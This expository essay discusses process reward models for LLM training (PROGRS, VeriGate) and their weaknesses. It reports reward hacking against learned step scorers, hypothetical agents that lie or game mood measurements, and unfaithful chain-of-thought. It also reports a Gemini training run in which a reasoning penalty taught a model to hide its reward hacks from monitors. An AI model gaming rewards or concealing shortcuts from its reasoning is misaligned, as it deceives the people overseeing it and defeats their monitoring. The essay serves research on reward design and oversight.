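A language model trained on learned step scores can earn high rewards for wrong solutions. The scoring model has learned what good reasoning usually looks like, and a wrong solution can look good at every step.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example. A model had to find the largest possible value of

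(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers w, x, y and z. It assumed that all four numbers should be equal, applied plausible inequalities and got 3/4. The values 3, 5, 5 and 3 already give 55/68, which is about 0.81, so the answer is wrong. But the steps fitted together well, and the solution got a process score of 0.736.

The PROGRS method has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above average. Most of the score depends on whether the answer is right. Each attempt also gets a bonus for its steps, but for wrong attempts the method first subtracts the average step score of the wrong attempts at that problem. Here that average was 0.643, so the bonus shrank from 0.736 to 0.093. Wrong attempts therefore get no bonus on average, though better ones can still score higher than worse ones.

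A small mathematics model trained with PROGRS solved 74.9% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 69.7% for a model trained on final answers alone. On problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, the two models solved 59.0% and 52.0%, respectively. PROGRS used eight attempts per problem, and the comparison model used sixteen.

*VeriGate* limits the role of step scores more strictly. If some attempts at a problem are right and others wrong, only the check on the answer counts. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, since the answers then give the model nothing to learn from. This happens often on hard problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. One model in the experiments failed every attempt on 45.6% of its training problems at first, and on 39.9% after a full round of ordinary training.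 VeriGate raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one. Training directly on combined step scores raised those scores but left the share of right answers flat.

VeriGate also compares the step scores only with one another, so a model gains nothing from a phrase that raises every score by the same amount. But a new phrase doesn't appear in every attempt at first. If it appears in one attempt out of eight, it gives that attempt an advantage, and training can spread the phrase until every attempt contains it.

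Both methods rely most on step scores when every attempt is wrong. In PROGRS, the answer of 3/4 would then earn its small bonus with no right answer scoring above it. VeriGate's data show that step scores match correctness reasonably well on easier problems but much less well on hard ones, where every attempt is likely to fail. The accuracy gains still suggest that imperfect step scores are better than none.

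The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against step-scoring reward models for its reasoning model R1. In its 2025 report on R1, it said that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labels would take too much work. DeepSeek also found that training on a learned step scorer leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the scorer to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the process. It still thought such models were useful for choosing among finished answers, where the solver isn't training on their scores.

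These remedies suit steps that are only a means to a right answer. If a step matters in itself, the final result shouldn't override its score. Suppose a customer-service agent succeeds honestly in one attempt, succeeds by lying in another and fails in a third. Because the results are mixed, VeriGate would ignore the step scores and reinforce the lie as much as the honest work. PROGRS would keep the step scores of the successful attempts, so the honest one could still receive a higher reward. A designer who wants to prevent lying would do better to make honesty a separate constraint.

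### When there are many good ways to do something

Step scores can also penalise good paths for being unfamiliar. The obvious way to factor 8,051 is to try each prime in turn, which takes 23 divisions. But 8,051 is also 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², so its factors are 90 − 7 = 83 and 90 + 7 = 97. A reward that counts steps that match a reference solution based on division would score this better method at or near zero.

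Learned step scores still make this mistake, though less crudely. In VeriGate's data, many correct solutions to hard problems have low step scores. Multiplying the step scores makes the problem worse, because a single score of 0.1 for an unusual but brilliant step limits the whole solution to 0.1. Multiplication also penalises length. At 0.95 per step, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.36, even if both are sound.

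The same thing could happen with lives. Suppose a reward model has learned from biographies that a good life is one long struggle followed by success. An assistant trained with that model would urge Berg's Crystal, who is happy trying everything once, to settle on a career.

Ruling out bad steps usually restricts an agent less than prescribing good ones. The rule "Don't cancel the flight until the caller has proved who they are" leaves the agent free to handle the rest of the call in any order. A reward for following an example conversation would penalise an agent that noticed the caller was upset and dealt with that first.

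### The path and the record of it

A reward can depend only on the record of a path. In the two-childhoods example, the system gained 3 points by lowering the first level from 5 to 2. If it could edit the records, it would gain the same 3 points by recording a 2 for a childhood that was really a 5. This would be better for the child than actually making the childhood worse, but the score would no longer measure anything about the child's life.

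Subtler versions would be easy to miss. Suppose a well-being app is rewarded for the rise in a user's mood between the first week and the tenth. It could ask about the first week late on Sunday night, when the user may feel low, and about the tenth on Saturday morning, when they may feel better. The measured mood could then rise even if every answer was sincere and the user was no happier overall.

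Developers often rely on the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. This reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, even when nobody penalises what it contains. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

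*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a Google training run in which developers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes.

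| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Shortcuts became more common during the run, but anyone monitoring it by counting suspicious terms would have thought they had fallen by more than half. If the last two rows count the same solutions, shortcuts rose from 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, to 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about a tenth.

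In a comparable run, the developers hid the reasoning, and the model still mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about shortcuts. But a model can also learn concealment without a penalty, as one run of the MONA loan experiment showed.

Some models may be better than others at leaving things out of their written reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this control didn't exist yet.

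Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. If developers leave the reasoning unscored, training is less likely to teach the model to hide things there, so the reasoning remains more useful as evidence. Developers can still penalise shortcuts in the solution itself, such as code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, but they need a way to detect such shortcuts without relying on the model's account.

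Developers can get an independent record of some actions. An airline's booking system can log whether an agent ran the identity check, and a transcript contains the caller's own words. A reward based on these records is much harder to fool than one based on the agent's note that "customer confirmed identity and accepted voucher". But an agent could still run the check and ignore the result, or get a yes from a caller who hadn't understood the question.

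The connections that narrativists care about are even harder to record. Kauppinen distinguishes the stories people tell about their lives from the actual relations between events. He thinks only the relations have narrative value, although a good story can make someone happier. When he discusses Velleman's redeemed marriage, he adds the condition that the person is right to see the troubled years as the foundation of their happiness. A reward model trained on people's accounts of their lives would have access only to the stories. An assistant that maximised its scores could persuade a couple that their ten bad years had made them happy, whether or not this was true.
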